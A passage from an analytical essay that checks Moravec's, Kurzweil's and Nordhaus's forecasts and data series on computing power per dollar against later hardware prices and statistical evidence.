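Moravec also checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so its chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. This is one-thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with that efficiency. But nobody had measured the efficiency,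 and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, 1/300 would have sounded just as plausible.

The retina argument gives about 10^12 to 10^14 instructions per second, depending on how one scales up from the retina to the whole brain. Other methods can give higher figures. For example, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough.

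### The forecasts and what happened

Moravec revised his forecast several times.

| Published | Brain estimate, per second | Hardware | Forecast date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1978 | 4 × 10^13 bits | $1 million of processors | About 1988 |
| 1988 | 10^13 operations | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 operations | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 instructions | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
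| 2009 | 10^14 instructions | Home computer | About 2029 to 2039 |

Moravec's first forecast was far too optimistic. He expected the microprocessor boom to cut the cost of computing 100-fold in five years and another tenfold in the next five, but in his own later list, MIPS per dollar rose only about 80-fold between 1977 and 1988.

The 1988 forecasts come from his book *Mind Children*, which used the same 1,000 MIPS for the retina but multiplied it by only 10,000. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had scaled by neuron count, although his later counts would give a factor of 1,000. The supercomputer he had forecast arrived early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second.

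In 1998 Moravec raised his brain estimate tenfold but kept roughly the same date, because he thought hardware progress had accelerated. The best value in his list was 119 MIPS per $1,000, which left the target 19.7 doublings away. Computing power per dollar would reach it in 2017 if it doubled every year, in 2023 if every 16 months, in 2026 if every 18 months and in 2036 if every two years. His forecast of the 2020s was therefore more cautious than one based on the yearly doubling he believed he was seeing.

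Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, checked the trend about halfway through. She converted instructions to floating-point operations with a relationship that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had found in past computers:

MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

where MFLOPS means millions of FLOP/s. For 100 million MIPS this gives about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which by her estimate of hardware prices cost $3 an hour. Extending the line on Moravec's graph to 2015 implied a price of about $1 for a billion FLOP/s, and Grace's estimate of the actual price was $3. By her figures, prices were falling tenfold every four years, so hardware was about two years behind the line.

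Ten years later, one consumer graphics card reached the target. NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 5090 in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,010 in 1997 dollars. It has 21,760 arithmetic units, each able to do two 32-bit operations per clock tick, and runs at about 2.41 billion ticks per second:

21,760 × 2 × 2.41 × 10^9 = 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s

The card just meets Moravec's target if one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, and exceeds it by a factor of about 3.5 with the conversion Grace used. The list price doesn't include the rest of the computer, and many buyers paid more than the list price for the card even before chip prices rose in 2026.

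But it is doubtful that floating-point ratings can be converted to MIPS at all. The card reaches its rated speed only when all its processing units are doing arithmetic at once. Moravec's MIPS came from benchmarks in which a processor also had to fetch data, carry out branches and wait for earlier results. Even in the formula based on past computers, the conversion rate changes with speed, from 2.3 floating-point operations per instruction at 1 MIPS to only 0.3 at 100 million MIPS. A graphics chip is still a reasonable choice for the task behind the estimate, since edge detection repeats one short calculation for every pixel.

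Moravec's forecast does much worse by his own measure, the speed of a computer's main processor. By 2009 he put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS, up from 350 MIPS for the 1997 Gateway, which is one doubling every two and a half years. He extended his forecast to another 20 or 30 years. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown he described, but she was looking at the price of floating-point arithmetic and he at home computers, whose clock speeds had stopped rising in the mid-2000s. At the pace of 1997 to 2009, a home computer's main processor would now run at about a million MIPS, a hundredth of the target.

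Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast came true in the middle of the decade he named, but only on a kind of chip that his list did not include. That is still a good result for a forecast made almost 30 years ahead.

### Whether AI follows the hardware

Moravec also argued that AI improves at the rate researchers' computers get faster. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS of computing power for three decades. After 1990 the speed of their machines doubled every year, reaching about 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

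Moravec's evidence from robot vision was that one MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track a complex grey patch and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Computer chess was his main exception to the long stall, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. By 1997, a chess machine could beat the world champion.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those fields needed fast processors. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought depended on how much a program knew, and Moravec had given no reason to expect progress there to follow hardware. Hanson also asked whether it would help to dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary machines get human-level hardware in year 20, while ten researchers with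 $10 million a year each for computing get it in year 14. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, a substantial concession that progress is limited by the amount of research as well as the speed of the machines.

Better software later reduced the computing power needed to play chess at grandmaster level. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires, playing at that level while searching fewer than 20,000 positions per second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

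Moravec set his threshold at $1,000 because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. When the commentator David Villa suggested that the investment might be worthwhile, Moravec replied that it would take hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people believed it would pay off. AI companies now spend billions on supercomputers. Moravec did foresee that training would need far more computing than use. He suggested that manufacturers could train robots on factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own, then copy the results into every robot. The largest training systems today have well over 1,000 times the power of a single graphics card.

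This spending supports his broader view that computing power matters a great deal for AI. It also means that the date when $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS has no special significance, since developers did not wait for it. Moravec (2003) expected human-scale robot intelligence "before 2050", about two decades after his date for the hardware.

Grace's figure of $3 an hour allowed a stricter test. If the brain estimate was right and hardware mattered far more than software, machines should already have been replacing people on a large scale in 2015. They were not, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong, but we cannot determine which from the price of computing alone.

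## Kurzweil's chart of computation per dollar since 1900

Ray Kurzweil plotted nearly the same quantity as Moravec. Moravec extended the hardware trend, but Kurzweil also took it as evidence for a general law of progress, under which a new technology would always take over when the current one reached its limits. He has published the chart several times since 1999, and the latest version contradicts part of what he claimed about the first.

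### The machines and the five technologies

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil plotted 49 machines by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. He sorted them into five technologies, which he called paradigms.

| Technology | Machines | Dates | First and last in the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical | 5 | 1900–1928 | Analytical Engine, National Ellis 3000 |
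| Relays | 3 | 1939–1941 | Zuse 2, Zuse 3 |
| Vacuum tubes | 11 | 1943–1955 | Colossus, IBM 704 |
| Separate transistors | 12 | 1958–1966 | Datamatic 1000, IBM 360 Model 75 |
| Integrated circuits | 18 | 1968–1998 | DEC PDP-10, Pentium II PC |

Kurzweil argued that each new computing technology arrived just when it was needed. In his view, Moore's law was only the fifth stage of a longer trend, which would continue after Moore's law ended.

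The list shows that growth continued while engineers changed technologies, but not that each old technology had stalled before it was replaced. The three relay computers on the list span two years, which is too short to tell whether relays had stopped improving, and vacuum tubes replaced them because tubes switched far faster. Kurzweil also put some machines in the wrong group. The Datamatic 1000 and the Univac II, his first two transistor computers, ran mainly on vacuum tubes, and the original PDP-10 used separate transistors.

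The 2005 version of Kurzweil's chart appeared in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The chart's source notes, headed *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, list Moravec's data, histories of computing, magazine articles and several chronologies on private websites. Few of these sources are first-hand records of what a machine cost or how fast it ran.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the reasoning behind his forecast. It can be written as four premises:

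1. An evolutionary process uses the results of one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially.
2. Technology is an evolutionary process that continues biological evolution.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially.
4. Any single method follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off. When it nears its limit, a new method replaces it.

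Kurzweil concluded that computing power per dollar would keep growing, at an increasing rate, throughout the twenty-first century. His 1999 book also gives a more abstract version of the argument, in which the time between important events shrinks as "order" increases. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reduces the argument to the claim that each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design.

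Engineers do use computers to design chips, so the feedback is real. But it produces steady exponential growth only if improvements do not get harder to find. In chipmaking they did get harder to find, and sustaining Moore's law took a growing number of researchers. The claim that a replacement always arrives in time is a generalisation from four past changes of technology.

In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over, but processor chips still have a single layer of silicon transistors. Much of the recent progress in price-performance came from chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, often with shorter number formats.

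Kurzweil also uses the law to forecast the Singularity, a transformation around 2045 in which people merge with AI and greatly multiply their intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) criticises him for treating an exponential trend as proof that this is inevitable. The chart can't prove that, because it measures only hardware. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that matching the brain's hardware was necessary but not sufficient for human-level ability.

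### The claim of double-exponential growth

In 1999 Kurzweil fitted a fourth-order polynomial to his 49 machines and reported a nearly straight line on the logarithmic chart, bending slightly upward. Two years later he described the same 49 points as an exponential curve on the logarithmic chart. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. Growth whose rate itself grows exponentially is called double-exponential, a form of superexponential growth.

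Yee redrew the chart in *Progress in computational power* and agreed that a straight line does not fit. But he used Kurzweil's data with one newer machine added, so his chart does not independently confirm this.

Kurzweil backed the claim with a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows in proportion to V:

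V = C₁ · W and dW/dt = C₂ · V

Together these give dW/dt = C₁C₂ · W, which is ordinary exponential growth at the rate C₁C₂. He then added N, total spending on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing that people pay for:

dW/dt = C₂ · N · V = C₁C₂N · W

The growth rate is now C₁C₂N, which rises exponentially with N, so growth is double-exponential. (Kurzweil's printed solution is wrong. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², in which the growth rate rises only in a straight line. But his equations do imply the result he wanted.)

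The formula that he fitted to the twentieth-century data is

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

It gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023.

The model and the formula disagree about how quickly the growth rate rises. In the model it rises as fast as spending does, but in the formula it rises only 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2% per year. Spending on computing grew far more than that between 1900 and 2000, as the industry went from tabulating machines to personal computers. If the formula is right, most of the extra spending did not speed up progress.

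Kurzweil also overstated how fast chips improve. In the 1999 book he wrote that every two years a chip gets twice as many transistors running at twice the speed, a fourfold gain, or a doubling every year. Even under ideal Dennard scaling, speed rises only 1.4-fold in that time, so the gain is 2.8-fold, or a doubling every 16 months.

### Doubling times in the 2024 version

The chart in *The Singularity is Nearer* starts in 1939 instead of 1900. Kurzweil limited it to programmable computers to make the machines easier to compare, and plotted the best price-performance achieved rather than a selection of notable machines. The first machine, Konrad Zuse's Z2, performed about 0.000007 computations per second per 2023 dollar. The last, from 2023, performed about 130 billion. Price-performance therefore doubled 54 times in 84 years, or once every 18 to 19 months. A tenfold error in either figure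 would change the average doubling time by about a month.

According to the book, a dollar in 2023 also bought about 1.6 trillion times as much computing power as in 1959, and 11,200 times as much as in 2005.

| Period | Growth in computations per dollar | Average doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1939–1959 | about 12,000× | 18 months |
| 1959–2005 | about 140 million× | 20 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200× | 16 months |

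These doubling times hardly shrink. In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil put the current doubling time at about one year. At that rate, a dollar would have bought 262,000 times as much computation in 2023 as in 2005, 23 times the increase he later reported. His 2001 formula gives nearly as large an overestimate. *The Singularity is Nearer* describes the trend as a roughly straight line and puts the doubling time at about 16 months, instead of the yearly doubling in the earlier versions.

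The difference affects his forecasts. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain at the time, by around 2023. His own figure for the best machine of 2023 is 1.3 × 10^14 per $1,000, which is about 90 times too low after adjusting for inflation. If computation per dollar doubled every 16 months, it would reach the target in about 2032. The forecast also assumed a change of unit that made the target easier to reach. Kurzweil expected computers after 2000 to do mostly the simple arithmetic of neural networks, which he thought was at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculation.

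The chart's last figure, 130 billion operations per second per dollar, matches Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip rated at 393 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, at a price of about $3,000. Google rents these chips out and doesn't sell them at retail, so any purchase price is an estimate. Most earlier entries are computers that customers could buy, and they worked with longer numbers.

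This switch has little effect on the trend. AMD's RX 7600, a graphics card that sold for $270 in 2023, performed 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 79 billion per dollar. Ending the series with that card would lengthen the doubling time since 2005 from 16 months to 17. However, the price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

The book is less accurate about the speed of one machine, a Google Cloud A3 virtual machine, which it credits with 26 billion billion operations per second. That speed would require more than 6,500 NVIDIA H100 chips, even at their highest 8-bit rating. An A3 virtual machine has eight, so the figure must describe a large cluster.

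### Tuomi's objections

In 2003, Tuomi criticized the data behind Kurzweil's chart. Kurzweil dated its first machine, Babbage's unfinished Analytical Engine, to 1900, although it was designed in the 1830s. Tuomi also disputed the price of the IBM 7090, a large transistor computer from 1959, and objected that many of the speeds were theoretical. Kurzweil replied that removing the two disputed machines would not change the trend.

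Kurzweil was right about the average growth rate. In his formula, price-performance doubles about 48 times between 1900 and 2000, or once every 25 months. A tenfold error in the first machine's price-performance would change the number of doublings by only 7%.

The upward bend is much more sensitive to the earliest machines. Only five of the 49 date from before 1939, and the earliest is the Analytical Engine, which was never built. Moravec's list puts it in 1910, which shows how arbitrary its date is. The formula gives a doubling time of 3.2 years between 1900 and 1940. If the formula's value for 1900 were ten times too high, the true doubling time would be 2.5 years, and if it were ten times too low, 4.3 years.

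Removing two machines does not answer the objection to theoretical speeds, which applies to many machines. But using theoretical speeds changes the doubling time only modestly. If the ratio of theoretical to real speed had grown tenfold between 1950 and 2000, the doubling time over those 50 years would be 22 months instead of 19.

A change in the type of machine could change the trend more. Until the early 1970s the list consists mostly of large machines for institutions, whereas all nine entries from 1982 onward are personal computers. The formula's doubling time falls from 24 months in 1950–1966 to 18 months in 1966–1998. If the move to personal computers contributed a single tenfold gain, about the advantage of the Commodore 64 over a workstation in Moravec's list, then without it the doubling time for 1966–1998 would be 21 months, and about half of the acceleration would disappear. Buyers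 of personal computers did benefit from that gain, but it would not recur, because a list can switch to mass-market machines only once.

The upward bend in the chart may also come from a single break in the growth rate. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus found a major break around World War II, when electronic computers appeared. A smooth line drawn through a period of slow growth and a later period of faster, steady growth will curve upward. Kurzweil's 2024 figures fit this explanation well, since the chart is nearly straight without the machines from before 1939. However, they are not a clean test, because he also changed how he chose the machines.

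### Extensions by Jurvetson and on LessWrong

The investor Steve Jurvetson has repeatedly updated Kurzweil's chart, with permission, since *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009). He plots only the best price-performance of each period. His version to 2024 shows a 10^21-fold improvement over 128 years, an average of one doubling every 22 months. Jurvetson describes the recent pace as one doubling every year.

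He acknowledges that thousands of other machines lie below the line, including everything Intel made in the previous 15 years. Graphics processors replaced Intel's chips at the frontier, and specialised AI chips, often rated on 8-bit arithmetic, then began to replace graphics processors. The chart is therefore useful for finding the best price for AI calculations, but of little use for ordinary programs, which can't use most of that speed. Its last point is a forecast for 2026 rather than a machine on sale. The chip is from Mythic, in which Jurvetson had invested.

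*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, added the RX 7600 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart. It concluded that the trend since 1900 had continued and put the current doubling time at 0.93 years. Other analysts had found doubling times of two or three years. The post argued that they had measured only the latest technology, which was levelling off, and that a new one might restore the long-run pace. On this view, price-performance could rise about 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with tenfold if growth were only exponential.

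When commenters asked about the fit, the author explained that it was done by eye, and to Kurzweil's curve rather than to the machines. The doubling time of 0.93 years therefore comes from the old curve and is not new evidence for it. The new point also falls well below Kurzweil's 2001 formula, which gives 10^16 operations per second per $1,000 for 2023, while the card offered about 8 × 10^13. A hundredfold gap is easy to overlook on a chart that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. A doubling time of 0.93 years would produce about 180-fold growth in seven years, or perhaps 260-fold if the doubling time keeps shrinking as the formula implies, rather than 1,000-fold.

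One commenter saw no theoretical reason to expect a double exponential, and pointed out that transistors cannot be smaller than atoms and that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The author answered that the price could keep falling through cheaper manufacturing even if chips stopped getting faster. That is a fair reply in the short term, but the materials and energy that go into a chip also cost money.

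Another commenter objected to the comparison of chips. The author had listed NVIDIA's RTX 4090 at 83 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is its speed for general arithmetic. The card's circuits for multiplying grids of numbers reach 661 trillion, or 1,321 trillion if they can skip some of the work. The same $1,600 card could be plotted at values that differ by a factor of 16, or four doublings.

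### Milestones from the origin of life to the computer

Kurzweil uses a different kind of chart to support his broader claim that technology continues an acceleration that began with life. For his 2005 book, he took milestones such as the first cells, the first humans, writing and the computer from 15 lists, so that he could not be accused of picking the events himself. He plotted how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. The points fell roughly along a straight line, and the intervals grew shorter toward the present.

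Theodore Modis, a physicist who had collected the lists, objected that the choice of milestones is subjective. He also argued that the milestones fit an S-curve, in which case the intervals between them will eventually lengthen again.

Using 15 lists doesn't help if all their compilers remember recent events in more detail. Suppose someone picks three events for every factor of ten in age, such as 1,000, 464, 215 and 100 years ago. The intervals are 536, 249 and 115 years, each about 54% of the age of the event that begins it. On logarithmic axes these points form a straight line, although the pattern comes only from how closely the compiler looked at each period.

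The end of the line is just as artificial, because no milestone on a list can be later than the present. The interval after an event therefore can't be longer than the event's age, so intervals must shrink toward whatever date the compiler calls the present. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this point in 2006 by showing that a chart of this kind drawn at any earlier date would also have placed the singularity at the time of drawing.

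## Nordhaus's cost series from hand calculation to the microprocessor

Nordhaus started with Moravec's list and rebuilt it from technical manuals and business histories. A draft from July 2001 had 107 devices, and the version he published in 2007 had 253. He estimated the cost of carrying out a computation rather than recording the purchase price of machines, as Moravec and Kurzweil had, which let him put a clerk's wages and a computer's price in the same series.

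### A scale that starts with pencil and paper

On Nordhaus's scale, a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has a computing power of 1. The VAX-11/780, the minicomputer that defines 1 MIPS, rates about 150 million.

Early calculators did little except add, so Nordhaus rated them by addition time and assumed that users multiplied by adding repeatedly. Part of his evidence on clerks' speed comes from a 1909 book by Burroughs, a maker of adding machines. According to the book, a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. The company had an interest in that result, but Nordhaus also ran his own tests.

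The speed of an abacus depends heavily on its user. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese champion averaged 75 seconds per addition task, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan averaged 120. The champion was about four and a half times as fast as a person with a pencil, but the requirements for the lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence suggest an advantage over the pencil of only about 10%.

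For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966:

power ∝ (word length − 7) × memory / (calculation time + input-output time)

Unlike Moravec, Knight counted the time a machine spends reading data and printing results, and he calibrated his formula to how machines performed on real programs. Nordhaus's 2002 draft takes the square root of this expression but the 2007 article does not, so neither version is enough to recompute the ratings. For later machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks, ending with SPEC's 2000 suite, which includes chess, data compression and weather modelling.

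Nordhaus links two performance measures through a machine rated on both. If the machine scores 50 on the old test and 200 on the new one, he divides all new scores by four to put them on the old scale.

### What a computation costs

Nordhaus charges each computation for a share of the machine and for the cost of running it:

cost per computation = (P × (r + d) / H + w) / (3,600 × S)

P is the machine's inflation-adjusted price, r the interest rate, d the yearly depreciation rate, H the hours of use per year, w the hourly operating cost, including labour, and S the number of computations per second. Nordhaus sets r and d at 10% each and H at 2,000 hours for every machine.

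The 2002 draft puts the cost of ENIAC, the electronic computer completed in 1946, at $3.3 million in 1996 dollars. Interest and depreciation come to $660,000 per year, or $330 per hour of use, and the draft's total implies another $15 per hour for operation. ENIAC was about 40,000 times as fast as a clerk, so for $345 it did 40,000 hours of clerical work, at just under one cent per hour. The draft puts the cost of an hour's calculation by hand at about $2.20, so ENIAC reduced the cost of calculation by a factor of about 250, far less than the gain in speed.

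Using the same r, d and H throughout has little effect on the trend. If true depreciation had risen from 10% to 30% as machines became obsolete faster, the latest costs would double, cancelling one of about 43 halvings since 1850. Operating costs matter more for individual machines, and made up 91% of the cost of a computation on the Data General Nova, a $7,600 minicomputer from 1969. But for typical machines, leaving them out would only reduce the gain between 1970 and 1990 from about 1,350-fold to 960-fold.

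### The axis that looked wrong

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) notes that the vertical axis of Nordhaus's 2001 cost chart appears to be mislabelled, because its scale differs from those of Moravec and others by about seven orders of magnitude.

The gap is between the cost of buying computing capacity and the cost of using it for a second. In Nordhaus's July 2001 draft, a typical computer of that year cost $1,730 and ran at 3,100 MIPS, so one MIPS cost 56 cents to buy. The chart's values are around $0.00000004, 13 million times smaller, because they show the draft's cost for a million calculations, or one MIPS used for one second. The values are sound, but the axis label, "Cost per MIPS-E" (MIPS-E is his equivalent of MIPS), is misleading because it suggests the cost of buying that capacity.

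The published version keeps this ambiguity. It puts the price of a million computations *per second* by hand at around $500, but that much computing power would require a million clerks. The exact figure in its table, $458, pays for 278 hours, or one million seconds, of a clerk's work, so it is the cost of a million computations. The growth rates are the same under either label, but the values on the chart are not purchase prices.

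### The break around the Second World War

In his abstract, Nordhaus puts the total improvement since manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold, depending on the standard. His main table has slightly different figures for 1850 to 2006: speed rose 2.05 trillion-fold, computations per dollar 7.1 trillion-fold, and the number of computations an hour's wages could buy 73 trillion-fold. The last figure is about ten times the second because wages rose about ten times as much as prices.

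Speed doubled every 3.8 years on average over that period, but this average does not fit any part of it well. To find the growth rate in each decade, Nordhaus fitted a spline, a line that can change slope at chosen years but cannot jump. He reports logarithmic rates, which are larger than the equivalent percentage falls, so the table shows them as ordinary percentages.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost per computation | Halving time |
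| --- | --- | --- |
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | (no clear trend) |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

The rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But another of Nordhaus's tables, which compares the median device of each period, shows the cost of a computation falling fivefold between hand calculation and the machines of 1900 to 1939. Doubtful entries may explain part of the difference, since they can flatten a fitted line without moving a median much. In the 2002 draft, four machines from 1919 to 1929 cost about five to eleven times as much per operation as a clerk. One was an IBM tabulator, which counted and sorted information on punched cards, so a rating based on arithmetic probably misses most of its value.

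Nordhaus warned of large errors in his estimates for the years before 1945. He considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of the same machine's performance could differ by a factor of three.

Such errors are too small to remove the break. The best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In the 2002 data, ENIAC was nearly 600 times as fast as the relay-based Zuse Z3 of 1941, and its computations cost a twentieth as much. A statistical test put the most likely year of the break at 1944, although it could not rule out neighbouring years. (Steady acceleration is an alternative reading of the same history.)

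Growth after the war was also uneven. Nordhaus found a second significant acceleration in 1985 and could not explain the slowdown before it. A change in the type of machine probably contributed to the slowdown in speed. In the 2002 draft, the representative computer of 1980 was only about a third as fast as the one for 1970, but it cost a nineteenth as much. The median device of the 1980s was only twice as fast as the median device of the 1970s, but its computations cost a twelfth as much.

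Other long series give a similar post-war average. AI Impacts found that MIPS per dollar had risen tenfold about every five years since the 1940s in Nordhaus's 2001 data, and every 5.6 years in an analysis by Sandberg and Bostrom. Sandberg and Bostrom used a dataset compiled by John McCallum, which apparently did not draw on Moravec's. But the published version of Nordhaus's series also relies on McCallum for the performance of computers up to 2003, so its agreement with their analysis is weaker confirmation than it seems.

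### What chaining hides

A chained index assumes that the conversion between two tests is the same for every machine. It also changes what counts as a computation, which in Nordhaus's series goes from a sum in a ledger to a small part of a physics simulation too large to finish by hand.

Nordhaus checked his chained index for accumulated error by testing a recent computer on the old task of adding and multiplying numbers. The computer, a 1.7-gigahertz Dell, did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. By Moravec's formula, it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion in the index. The two figures differ by only about 15%, even though the index links machines across more than a century. This supports the index for arithmetic, but the test doesn't measure how much computers improved at other tasks.

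Nordhaus argued that the index, if anything, understates progress. A price index for addition alone would look much the same, but one for today's tasks would have fallen faster, because those tasks were impossible a century ago.

Over shorter periods the error can go the other way. SPEC's programs include quantum physics, which few households need, and it gives each task equal weight whatever its economic importance. On WorldBench, a magazine's test of ordinary office and home software, performance per dollar rose 68% per year from 1992 to 2002, compared with 86% in Nordhaus's index. Over ten years, those rates give gains of 180-fold and 490-fold. Someone who mainly wrote letters and kept accounts therefore gained less from new computers than Nordhaus's series implies.

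### Why official prices fell more slowly

At the rate in Nordhaus's comparison table, the US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell about 700-fold relative to other prices between 1969 and 2004. The article's text gives a slightly faster rate of decline, which implies a fall of about 3,000-fold. At Nordhaus's own rate for almost the same period, the price of computing power fell about 50 million-fold.

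Government statisticians use hedonic indexes, which estimate what buyers pay for each feature of a computer, such as memory or disk size, and adjust the price for improvements in those features. Nordhaus points out that these indexes contained no direct measure of how fast a computer completes a task. An earlier official formula for desktop computers included clock speed, but also whether the machine came with speakers or a fax modem.

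Nordhaus's second reason, which he considers more important, is that buyers now pay for much besides computation. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. But by his own calculation, this explains little of the gap, which is about 30 percentage points. If computation's share of a computer's value had fallen from 100% in 1965 to 25% in 2005, excluding the rest would raise the yearly price fall only from 45% to 48%.

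The two kinds of index also measure different things. A hedonic index is meant to measure what improvements are worth to buyers, and a computer that runs twice as fast is rarely worth twice as much. Nordhaus accepts that the value of an extra computation probably fell about as fast as its cost. He estimates that the computing power available per hour worked in the United States rose from the equivalent of a thousandth of a clerk in 1900 to about one clerk by mid-century and a trillion clerks by 2005, but workers' productivity rose far less.

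### The forecast in the drafts

Nordhaus's drafts also included a forecast. In the 2002 version, he estimated the human brain's computing power at 10^15 FLOP/s, about a million times that of a top personal computer. Assuming growth of 80% per year, he predicted that supercomputers would match the brain within six years, and that a small machine with the same capacity would cost about $2,000 by 2025 and $1 by 2035. At that growth rate, however, the fall from $2,000 to $1 would take 13 years, not ten.

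The first date was right, since IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. The forecast for 2025 was about ten times too optimistic for 32-bit arithmetic, judging by that year's $1,999 RTX 5090 graphics card. In the 2007 article, Nordhaus dropped the dates and wrote only that computers were approaching the brain's capacity.

### Coyle and Hampton's extension to 2022

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued the series to test whether slower progress in computers could explain the weaker productivity growth in many countries since the mid-2000s. They used SPEC scores for ordinary processors, mostly in high-end servers, and chained the 2000, 2006 and 2017 versions of the benchmark. For example, they converted between the last two versions using a Cisco server that scored 83 on one 2006 test and 9.86 on its 2017 successor.

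SPEC publishes two kinds of score. "Speed" measures how quickly a computer finishes one task, and "rate" measures throughput, the amount of work it completes when running many copies at once. Each has a version for whole numbers (integers) and one for floating-point arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton fitted a spline to each:

log₁₀(performance) = a + b₁ · year + b₂ · max(0, year − 2005) + b₃ · max(0, year − 2015)

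The slope is b₁ before 2005, b₁ + b₂ in the next decade and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ after 2015. They chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had ended at about that time, and 2015 to space the breaks evenly. Their coefficients imply these yearly growth rates:

| Performance of processors | Before 2005 | 2005–2015 | After 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One task, integer | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| One task, floating-point | 36% | 25% | 14% |
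| Throughput, integer | 32% | 42% | 20% |
| Throughput, floating-point | 22% | 39% | 19% |

Growth in single-task speed slowed after 2005 and again after 2015. Throughput grew faster after 2005, as manufacturers added cores, and its growth slowed only after 2015. Progress therefore slowed in the mid-2000s only for users whose work could not be divided among many cores.

Coyle and Hampton calculated costs by matching the scores to processor prices and applying Nordhaus's formula for interest and depreciation. They report average falls of 19.5, 9.0 and 1.4 "percent" per year for the three periods, but these are changes in base-10 logarithms. The actual falls are 36%, 19% and 3% per year, and the table converts the rest the same way.

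| Yearly fall in cost | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One task, integer | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| One task, floating-point | 30% | 17% | 15% *rise* |
| Throughput, integer | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| Throughput, floating-point | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| Average of the four | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| Official price index for chips | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The average halving time lengthened from about 1.5 years to more than three years and then to more than 20 years. The last figure depends heavily on the rise in the cost of single-task floating-point work. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing and chip shortages after 2020 contributed to that rise.

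The cost estimates are also less reliable than the performance estimates. The integer throughput trend, for example, uses 7,921 observations of performance but only 299 with a price. Before 2005, throughput grew 32% per year while the cost per unit of throughput fell 44% per year, which would mean that processor prices fell by about a quarter every year. Differences between the two samples may explain part of that implied price decline.

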